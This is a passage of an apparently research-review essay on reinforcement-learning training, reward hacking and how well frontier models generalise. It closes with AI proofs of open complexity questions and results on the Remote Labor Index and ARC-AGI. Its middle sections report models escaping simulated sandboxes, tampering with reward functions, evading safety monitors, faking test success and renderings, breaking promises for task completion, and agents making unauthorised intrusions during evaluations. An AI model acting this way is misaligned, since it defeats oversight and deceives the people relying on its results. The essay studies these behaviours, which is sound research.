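total length = length of the best model of the data + what that model still can't predict

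The first part is structure that a learner could reuse, and the second is noise to that learner. A page of identical letters has almost no structure to learn and no noise, while a page of random digits is all noise. Useful tasks have plenty of structure, though how much of it a model can find depends on the model's size and how long it can compute.

A model that proposes tasks from its own fixed parameters adds no information in the ordinary sense, but it can still learn from those tasks. Multiplying two large primes is easy, whereas recovering them from the product is hard, so a model can set a factoring problem that it can't yet solve and already know the answer. By practising on such problems, it may learn a reusable method. After that, similar problems teach it little, and the proposer needs a new kind of task or a new source. Liu and colleagues recommend improving the proposer and the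 grader as the solver improves, giving the model more capacity as it learns, and seeking outside information.

They also cite Absolute Zero, whose proposer tends to write trivial programs that return their input, much like the example it started from. The proposer's reward discourages puzzles that the solver always solves. But the system stores every valid deduction or abduction puzzle, regardless of its reward, and reuses them as examples and to fill incomplete batches.

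Wang and colleagues turned the idea of information gain into a warning signal. After each round, they train a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then measure how much harder the next round's text is for it to predict:

gain = average difficulty of the new text − average difficulty of the old text

In the R-Zero run, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked and six before the decline began. That is useful early warning, but the measure detects only unfamiliar text. Nonsense would score well, and so would a proposer that alternated between two old topics, because each round is compared only with the one before it. The measure also doesn't show whether the labels are correct.

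### What remains fixed

These methods are open-ended because the list of tasks has no end and the proposer's target changes as the solver improves. A puzzle that earns the proposer 0.75 today may earn nothing once the solver has mastered it, so the model has no final score to reach. But people still decide what a task can look like. Absolute Zero's proposer can write any suitable program, but only for three kinds of puzzle, and SCOPE's Challenger is limited to four types of task and to Wikipedia. XLand's generator had the same kind of limit, since it could produce an enormous number of games but no pit without an exit.

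Benchmarks also influence self-play through design choices made outside the training loop. Zhao and colleagues judged each part of their design by average benchmark scores in mathematics and code. Keeping the puzzle types that raise those averages is a sensible way to build a system, but it fits the training tasks to the benchmarks even though no test question enters training.

Choosing when to stop training has a similar effect. A developer who ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and published round 4 because it scored best would be using the benchmark to select the model, and some of that model's lead could be luck. Kwan and colleagues avoid part of this problem by reporting the last checkpoint of every iteration, whatever its score. Wang and colleagues stop training once the information gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. Their rule doesn't use benchmark scores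 during the run, although they use benchmark accuracy to show that it stops at the right time.

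## Training on many flawed graders: models that pursue the score

Exam questions, software repairs, rubric-scored tasks and self-made puzzles all come with a grader. A model could learn to rely on there always being a grader, as the CoinRun agent relied on the coin's position. Such a reward seeker would work out what the grader checks and aim for that, whatever the task. As long as graders reward what developers want, a reward seeker behaves just like a model that is trying to do what its developers want.

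Reward hacking doesn't require a model to seek reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip. This is hacking, but the model may be following a fixed habit without any notion of a grader. Conversely, a reward seeker may never cheat if it expects the grader to penalise cheating. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether training that rewards many different hacks produces a model that seeks reward in general.

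### Eighty hackable environments

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments it knew to be faulty. For each environment, either monitoring had caught a model hacking it during at least one real training run, or reviewers had found that hacking was possible. The model trained on them was in the same class as Claude Opus, one of the company's large models, and it learned to cheat often.

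Anthropic then tested the model in simulated scenarios, some based on security incidents from that summer. Another language model generated the responses to the model's tool calls, so no real system was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems, including those of outside companies, to get an answer key. In other tests it tampered with its own reward function, gave dangerous advice to satisfy a grader, and tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat. In one simulation it took a harmful step even after finding notes from an earlier agent that had considered the same step and stopped for ethical reasons.

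The model misbehaved when there was a score to gain. In tests without a clear grader, or where misbehaviour would not have earned a high reward, it appeared aligned. Anthropic found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current task. This pattern makes such a model hard to catch, and ordinary alignment tests gave little sign of a problem.

Before the training on hackable environments, the same model never launched an unauthorised attack in these simulations. Several released Claude models didn't misbehave to the same degree as the trained model. The comparison with the starting model is good evidence that the extra training caused the change, but it can't separate the effect of the environments' flaws from the effect of more reinforcement learning. Training another copy for equally long on repaired versions of the 80 environments would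 separate the two. The released models are a partial substitute for that test, since they also went through extensive reinforcement learning, but they differ from the experimental model in other ways.

The experiment is probably closer to a worst case, although Anthropic considers it a plausible picture of what a real training run might produce without the company's efforts against reward hacking. Even a careless developer would have many sound environments, where only honest work earns a reward, and these would counteract the flawed ones. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good conduct could substantially reduce both hacking and reward seeking.

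### Open models that cheated and little else

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, got a milder result. It trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of coding environments with loopholes. The researchers didn't tell the models about the loopholes, but both found them by trial and error. gpt-oss-120b often wrote "let's cheat" before exploiting one. In one environment, the researchers had protected the tests from tampering and expected the model to need to reason about each problem to evade them. Instead, the model replaced the program that ran its commands with a dummy that always reported success.

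On unfamiliar tests, the trained models both tried to cheat and succeeded more often than the original ones. But they usually stopped after trying the first exploit they thought of. In a maze task, the model could reach the file that computed the reward. It rarely looked, but exploited the file when it did. The researchers concluded that the models had learned a set of tricks and some inclination to use them, but not a general drive for reward.

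The researchers found almost no wider misalignment. On six tests of behaviour such as sabotage and cooperation with malicious users, both models scored about zero after training, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The researchers also tried to provoke a change in the model's character by telling it in the strongest terms that cheating was evil and forbidden, while training continued to reward it for cheating. The model briefly cheated less, then returned to its old rate, and it still showed no misalignment on the wider tests.

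*Investigating reward hacking*, by EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, shows that two models with similar skill at finding exploits can differ greatly in how often they use them. The group fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new types. When a prompt told them to look for exploits, both models found about 35%. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS still exploited flaws in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

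Anthropic's and Redwood's results conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's model, like Redwood's, behaved well when no score was at stake, so neither experiment produced a generally malicious model. When there was a score, Redwood's models often gave up after one attempt, while Anthropic's carried out long sequences of harmful actions.

The models' limited ability may explain some of this. To seek reward in an unfamiliar setting, a model has to guess how the grader works and plan accordingly, and Redwood's models often guessed wrong. Redwood's environments were also nearly all software tasks, and were probably less realistic than those in Anthropic's real training runs. The researchers acknowledge that they may have trained too little, especially with Kimi, which was harder to train.

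Earlier experiments had found broader effects. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model on hackable coding environments and found misalignment in every test they ran. The UK AI Security Institute then repeated the experiment with open models and found some misalignment, but inconsistently. Both teams had first trained their models on documents describing the hacks, which Redwood did not do. Such documents might teach a model to associate cheating with a bad character. They can't be the whole explanation, because both teams also saw misalignment when they put the information in a prompt instead. Redwood's two models aren't immune to broad misalignment either, since supervised training on insecure code can cause it in both. The published results may also overstate how common the effect is, because failed attempts to produce it are less likely to be reported.

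### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Anthropic and Redwood both set out to train models that cheat. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, studied whether a real training run also produces reward seeking. They examined versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers could not rely on stating the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code the user wanted. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), describes how they instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on invented documents such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of a model trained on documents in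 which OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. Another copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on roughly 9,200 documents, which described only what each party wanted and not how AI models behave, so that the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

The measure compares how often the two copies use comprehensions:

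grader gap = rate when the grader wants comprehensions and the leadership wants loops − rate when the grader wants loops and the leadership wants comprehensions

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its developers has a negative gap, and one that ignores both parties has a gap near zero. The documents have to give the two parties conflicting preferences because a model that learns only the grader's preference may infer that everyone shares it. It would then write comprehensions to please the user, which would look like reward seeking.

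Before averaging over tests, the researchers convert each rate p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate near 0 or 100% has little room to move. A 9-point rise from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, while a 9-point rise from 50% to 59% multiplies them by about 1.4.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right party each time. They also applied it to Redwood's cheating models. The average gap on comprehensions was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to hack. Kimi changed far less, which fits Redwood's impression that it had learned hacking less thoroughly. The result for gpt-oss-120b complicates Redwood's conclusion, because a model that seemed to have learned mainly a set of tricks had also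 become much more responsive to a grader's wishes on a point of style unrelated to cheating.

In the o3 run, the average grader gap over 14 coding tests tended to rise as training went on. A test of honesty showed a larger change. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. The documents now set task completion against honesty, and these are the shares of attempts in which the model broke its promise:

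| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The later version had broken its promise at close to the same 87% rate before it trained on any of the documents, so the documents did not make it dishonest. Once it believed that the grader wanted honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though the documents claimed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task done. Such a model would score well on an honesty benchmark, but the score would be a poor guide to its behaviour where it expects a different grader or none. In a second test, on falsifying regulatory reports, the gap was again small for the earlier version and large for the later one.

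The gaps between other parties, such as users and the leadership, stayed comparatively flat. They should have grown too if later versions were simply better at absorbing what the documents claim, so it is more likely that the model's response to graders specifically changed. However, the evidence comes from one training run of a model that is old by the standards of late 2026, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

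Someone who read only the models' written reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour. In tests designed to provoke reward seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its internal activity differed between environments that were easy to hack and those that weren't, and the difference grew during training. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so some of its performance in training depended on that representation.

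### Why variety could make this worse

In the experiments with games and puzzles, more varied training corrected narrow habits. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 3 December 2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, gives reason to doubt that it will also correct reward seeking. The paper's framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies how training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward seeking.

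A model can earn the same reward in more than one way. In a coding environment, it might know a trick for that particular set of tests, or it might look for and use clues about how the grader works. Reinforcement strengthens whichever approach produced a high-scoring attempt. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that it also strengthens the motivation behind the approach, and that both carry over to other tasks to the extent that those tasks are similar. Working out what the grader rewards therefore carries over much more widely than a trick for one set of tests, because it is useful in any task with a grader.

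Now suppose the developer spreads the same computation over more environments. Each environment gets fewer attempts, so each local trick gets less practice, but the general strategy can still get practice in all of them. Some invented numbers show the effect. Let training consist of 2,000 rewarded attempts, each of which adds 0.01 to the strength of a local trick in one environment and 0.005 to the strength of reward seeking everywhere. Reward seeking starts 5 units behind, because the model rarely tries it at first. After training on N environments,

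strength of each local trick = 0.01 × 2,000 / N

strength of reward seeking = 0.005 × 2,000 − 5

With two environments, each local trick reaches 10 and reward seeking reaches 5, so the model mostly uses the tricks. With ten environments, the tricks reach only 2, and reward seeking is still at 5. (In a real run the two would also compete for the same attempts, which this sketch ignores.)

*Physics of RL* finds a similar trade-off in an earlier, separate toy model. In that model, enough variety makes reward seeking dominant by the end, however unlikely it is at the start. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the variety required by about the same factor.

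The argument applies equally to other general strategies, including good ones. Reading instructions carefully and checking one's work also earn reward on almost every task, so variety should favour them too. Which strategy wins depends on how much reward each one earns. If graders accept only good work, guessing what they reward brings little advantage over doing the work, but each loophole increases that advantage. In *RLVE*, where a program could check each puzzle exactly, training on more puzzle types improved results on unseen ones. The new argument gives no reason to doubt that result.

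Once a model seeks reward, more variety in its training environments may not help. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agent, because running to the right then sometimes earned nothing. No corresponding change exists for a reward seeker. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward gets a high reward in any new environment, so training does not penalise it. A developer can make the grader harder to predict, but training still rewards the model for predicting it better.

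So far, experiments have tested the prediction only indirectly. The o3 results fit it, but the gap grew as that run got longer, so they can't separate the effect of variety from that of longer training. Redwood deliberately used varied loopholes and saw only limited generalisation, which seems to count against the prediction. But its environments varied mainly within software, and its models may have been too weak to benefit from a general strategy. A direct test would train copies of one capable model on different numbers of environments, with the same total computation and the same share of faulty graders, and measure the grader gap.

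### Repairing environments during training

In February 2026, Anthropic staff noticed a habit of this kind spreading in a real training run. Claude Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had generalised from environments that did. It had also learned to game a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a version that had not yet learned these habits, and changed the environments before continuing.

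By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that ran them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Each had to pass a new review before returning to training.

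The 10% covers several kinds of fault, so it doesn't measure how often models cheated. It may be too low, since some flawed environments escaped detection. Automated monitors correctly flagged others, but human reviewers dismissed the alarms as false and the environments stayed in use. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro suggests that faults on this scale are not unusual.

Anthropic discovered another fault that could have hidden reward hacking. In a fraction of its runs, misconfigured software had trained on the model's private reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because a model may then omit its plans to cheat from its reasoning, one of the main places to notice a hack.

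Anthropic credits this work as a major reason why its released models are less likely to seek reward in dangerous ways. That is plausible, and the model trained on the 80 faulty environments shows what the work may have prevented. But the released models also differ from that one in ways other than environment quality, so it's hard to say how much the reviews contributed. Anthropic also suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to its security incidents that summer.

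Repairs remove the reward for particular hacks, and developers also try to change what a model learns from the hacks they miss. One method, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that a shortcut is acceptable, so that taking it no longer means defying the developer. Højmark and colleagues describe this as a partial remedy that can still generalise badly. They also worry that a reward seeker trained directly against misbehaviour might learn only that graders now penalise it in certain settings, and its behaviour on a test would improve even if that were all it learned.

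### Cheating outside training

Evaluations also have graders, so habits from training can reappear there. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, the site for sharing models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal answer keys. This fits reward seeking, since information about the scoring can help a model aim for a higher score even when there is no answer to steal. But an agent may also look for the criteria simply because it is unclear what counts as success, so the motive alone doesn't prove that training had made these agents reward seekers.

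Claude models also gained unauthorised access to real systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, where the prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic attributes the behaviour to recklessness and a tendency to explain away evidence that the systems were real. When Anthropic simulated one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

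These incidents fit the reward-seeking explanation less well. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with a reminder of which systems were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns after reading it. A tendency to continue what it was already doing explains this better than a calculation about what the grader would reward. Biased reasoning also did not become more common during the reinforcement learning runs that Anthropic examined. The company found no single cause in its training, though adding alignment environments reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

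*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in early December 2026, compares how often current models cheat across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The two Google models' rates differed by a factor of almost eight, so frequent cheating is not an inevitable result of modern training, or even of one company's methods.

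A low cheating rate is harder to interpret than a high one, because a reward seeker that recognises a test for cheating would also behave well on it. Only months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected for any public model in one of its standard set-ups. OpenAI may have removed much of the tendency since then, or GPT-6.2 Astra may be a reward seeker that recognised the test. To find out which, researchers would have to change what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and check whether it still declines to cheat.

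## Frontier models on new kinds of work and unsolved problems

The best evidence that heavily trained models can do more than fit their tests comes from previously unsolved problems. Benchmark answers can leak, and developers can imitate a benchmark's format. In November 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI settled two questions in theoretical computer science that had been open for about half a century, so no answers could have leaked.

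### Two open questions

The first question concerned the permanent, a close relative of the determinant that students learn in school. For a table of numbers with the rows (a, b) and (c, d),

determinant = ad − bc

permanent = ad + bc

For a larger table, each formula has one product for every way of picking an entry from each row without using a column twice. A 20 × 20 table has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products. The determinant, which has a minus sign on half of them, can still be computed quickly using shortcuts. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, is an algebraic version of P ≠ NP, the claim that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, many experts saw resolving it as a prerequisite for settling P versus NP,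 which remained open in early December.

Anthropic released a proof of the conjecture on 23 November, and OpenAI released another about four hours later, as 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, reports. Anthropic's theorem says that computing the permanent of an n × n table with additions and multiplications takes at least

2^(c × (log n)^(4/3))

operations for large n, where c is some positive constant. A fixed power such as n^k equals 2^(k × log n), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually outgrows k × log n however large k is. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that OpenAI's version has 5/4 in place of 4/3. That is a weaker bound, but it also outgrows every fixed power.

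The second question was how fast anyone can multiply two n × n matrices. The school method takes about n³ operations, so doubling n means eight times the work. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method with an exponent of about 2.81, and later refinements had lowered it to about 2.371 by 2024. The exponent can't go below 2, because the result has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the lowest possible. OpenAI published a method with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, in October 2026, and on 24 November it released a proof that no method can do better, which means that doubling n takes at least about 4.8 times the work.

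### Old ingredients

If no proof of a problem exists, a model can't have memorised one, and no paraphrased copy can get past a filter. But the models did have existing techniques to build on. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory of Strassen's to split the problem into two cases, then handles one with a rank argument and the other with diagonalization. Diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list, is more than a century old.

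Human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, so this is hardly an objection. Which techniques the proof uses is more significant. Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known research programme on the permanent, relied on algebraic geometry, and Anthropic's proof uses essentially none. Tom Gur, a Cambridge researcher whom 张 quotes from New Scientist, thinks the result goes far beyond earlier techniques.

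The matrix result is even harder to explain as recall, because the common expectation in the literature was wrong. A model that repeated what experts believed would have tried to prove that the exponent is 2. The one recent hint came after OpenAI's October paper, when three human researchers showed that 9/4 was the best that its particular kind of argument could achieve, though this left open whether another kind could do better. The November proof rules that out. As Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the proof assumes that a faster algorithm exists and uses it to repeatedly compress a network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network becomes smaller than a separate theorem allows, so the faster algorithm can't exist. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix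 Mult* (2026) describes having considered that 9/4 might be optimal, but adds, "It never occurred to me that 2.25 would be proven optimal."

### A field with a grader

Both proofs still come from a field where a program can check the work. The companies released them with versions for the proof assistant Lean. Lean can check a proof without an answer key, so a developer can use it to reward attempts at both solved and unsolved problems. The models had probably proved theorems before, though these two questions were new to them. The proofs show that practice on problems within human reach can lead to results beyond it in the same subject, but not that the same practice improves medical advice.

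With a reliable checker, failed attempts also matter little, because a developer can run thousands of attempts and keep whatever passes. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) gives a rare indication of the failure rate. In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, but the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it received, so it must have attempted more than 3,700. That success rate is very high for problems that specialists had failed to solve, but a reader who saw only the 372 successes would overestimate the system's reliability.

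On Chatbot Arena, choosing the best of 27 variants inflated the published score because some of the winner's lead was luck. But if Lean accepts one of a model's thousand attempts at a proof, that proof is valid even if the model found it by luck. Selecting the one success matters only for predicting how the model will do on the next problem.

The checking has limits. OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts that had no Lean version after a sign error came to light. Lean also checks only the statement it is given. Maier points out that the formal version of the matrix theorem leaves out division, which the written theorem allows. This makes little difference here, because Strassen showed in 1973 that over infinite fields an algorithm can avoid division and keep the same exponent, but someone had to compare the two statements to notice the omission. Several researchers have also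 proved the October method's result again in their own ways, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains it to other specialists.

### Freelance projects

Most paid work can't be checked automatically the way Lean checks proofs. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed, including architectural plans, games, product designs and audio edits. Each of the 240 projects, which the researchers bought from the freelancers, comes with the original brief, the input files and the freelancer's own result. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private, and web searches don't turn up any of the descriptions, so direct contamination is unlikely.

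The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the finished work. Three people then compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. The same weakness appeared when developers used rubrics as rewards.

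In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects, or about six. Of the agents' deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete, including an 8-second video for a client who had asked for 8 minutes.

The paper reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but that figure isn't very informative when nearly everything fails, because two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. It is more reassuring that judges picked opposite winners only 5.9% of the time when they compared two agents' work, with ties allowed. They spent about 11 minutes on each verdict, which is enough to notice a corrupted file but perhaps not a subtle error in a floor plan. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved.

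Scores have improved quickly. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 凤凰网. US export controls had interrupted that evaluation after 218 projects, but the model would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the others.

The models improved between the first result and the July one, but the set-up also changed. The Center for AI Safety, which runs the index with Scale AI, had added a second agent that played a demanding client. It opened the files, compared them with the brief and sent the work back until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 per project and the other models $50. A check like this catches empty files and truncated videos, so part of the rise from 2.5% to 16.1% probably came from this change, though the model still had to be able to fix the faults that the check found.

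The Center also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which ranked the models roughly correctly but got their scores wrong. It overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold and Claude Opus 4.8 about two and a half times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry. A developer who used such a judge to provide the reward in training would have rewarded the model for faking renderings.

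This makes the index harder to train towards than SWE-bench, which has automatic tests, but developers can still train on similar work with a weaker grader. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 per sample, far less than labs usually pay for a training task, though turning a sample into an environment costs extra. The 16.1% result is therefore strong evidence that Fable 5 can handle some projects it has never seen, but weaker evidence that it can handle types of project it has never practised. The index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team.

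### Robotics and a series of puzzles

Robotics and electronics are further from a language model's usual work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models made substantial progress on robotics evaluations and designed three working electronic devices from scratch.

Some of the progress in robotics may come from practice at similar tasks, rather than from skill with text and code carrying over to physical tasks. A simulator can automatically grade attempts at controlling a robot, which makes it a convenient training environment.

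ARC-AGI's designers have tried to deal with this problem by changing the test. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, introduced the first version in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to another grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising solutions doesn't help. Language models did badly for five years. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained it on part of the public puzzle set, which the rules allowed.

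The second version, from March 2025, kept the grids but used rules that interact or depend on context. Reasoning models first scored below 10%, and the best passed 50% before the end of the year. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, then found a sign that models had trained on the format. Its prompt presented the puzzles as grids of digits and didn't mention ARC or colours, but Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colours for the digits in its reasoning.

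Familiarity with ARC's colour code, in which 3 means green, suggests that the training data contained plenty of ARC material, though it doesn't solve a hidden puzzle. Practice with many similar puzzles may teach a model which kinds of rule to try first, an advantage that new grids can't remove. Similarly, practice with multiple-choice questions raised MMLU scores without any leaked answers.

The third version therefore dropped the fixed examples. Since March 2026 the solver has had to play small games without instructions, working out the controls and the goal by trial, and it scores higher for using fewer actions. People could complete all the games, while the leading models of that month scored below 1%. Scores from March are a poor guide to the models of December, but the drop shows that models that had become good at inferring rules from examples did very poorly when they had to gather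 the examples themselves. Ning and colleagues' small gains from training on games with hidden rules support the same conclusion.

### Uneven skills and a combined score

Agents' skill at paid work is just as uneven. According to 凤凰网, the time a person needed for a project on the Remote Labor Index was a poor guide to how hard it was for an agent, although this measure works fairly well in programming. In the first round, the agents did best at image generation, report writing, simple data visualisation and audio editing, such as separating vocals from accompaniment. They often failed where they had to look at their own work and correct it. In their 3D renderings, a house might change its appearance from one view to the next.

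Against this unevenness stands the fact that benchmark scores mostly rise together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale by giving each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b × (C_m − D_b)))

The formula is much like the Arena's, with a benchmark in place of the opposing model. One number per model can summarise many tests only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. If developers raised each score by training for that test alone, with no effect on the other scores, the index would fit the results badly.

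However, the scores could move together because the models have a general ability that helps on every subject, or because the developers with the most computation train on every popular subject at once. The study by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt supports the first explanation to some extent, because rankings on different benchmarks agreed more closely after every model had been trained for each test. But the study used small models and supervised training.

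A single number can also hide differences that matter to a customer. 凤凰网 reports that in the Remote Labor Index's July results, Fable 5 scored 16.1%, almost twice Claude Opus 4.8's 8.3%. Fable 5's larger budget may explain part of the gap. If scores on freelance work rise steeply with general capability, a small difference in capability could also produce a large difference in score. Or Fable 5 may be better at this kind of work than its average suggests.

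### Undisclosed training tasks

Choosing between such explanations would require knowing what the models practised, and developers don't publish their training tasks. Zeng and colleagues could say that a puzzle type was new to their model because they had kept it out of training themselves. Nobody outside Anthropic can say whether floor plans or logos were new to its models. A private project is an unseen task, but training may have included thousands of tasks of the same type. The controlled transfer studies can't settle this for frontier models, because they used much smaller models and far shorter training.

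For the same reason, none of these results can be credited to a particular reward design. A frontier model may have been trained with answer checks, software tests, rubrics and learned judges, on top of a larger pre-training run, and it may also get more computation at test time. The VP ≠ VNP proof came from an internal research version of Claude. That model's rewards could have come from Lean, a learned verifier like DeepSeek's, or both. At this scale, only the developers can run the experiments needed to separate these influences or test for transfer. To separate the influences, they would need two training runs that differ only in the reward. To test for transfer, they would need to leave one whole kind of work, such as architecture, out of training and then try the model on it.
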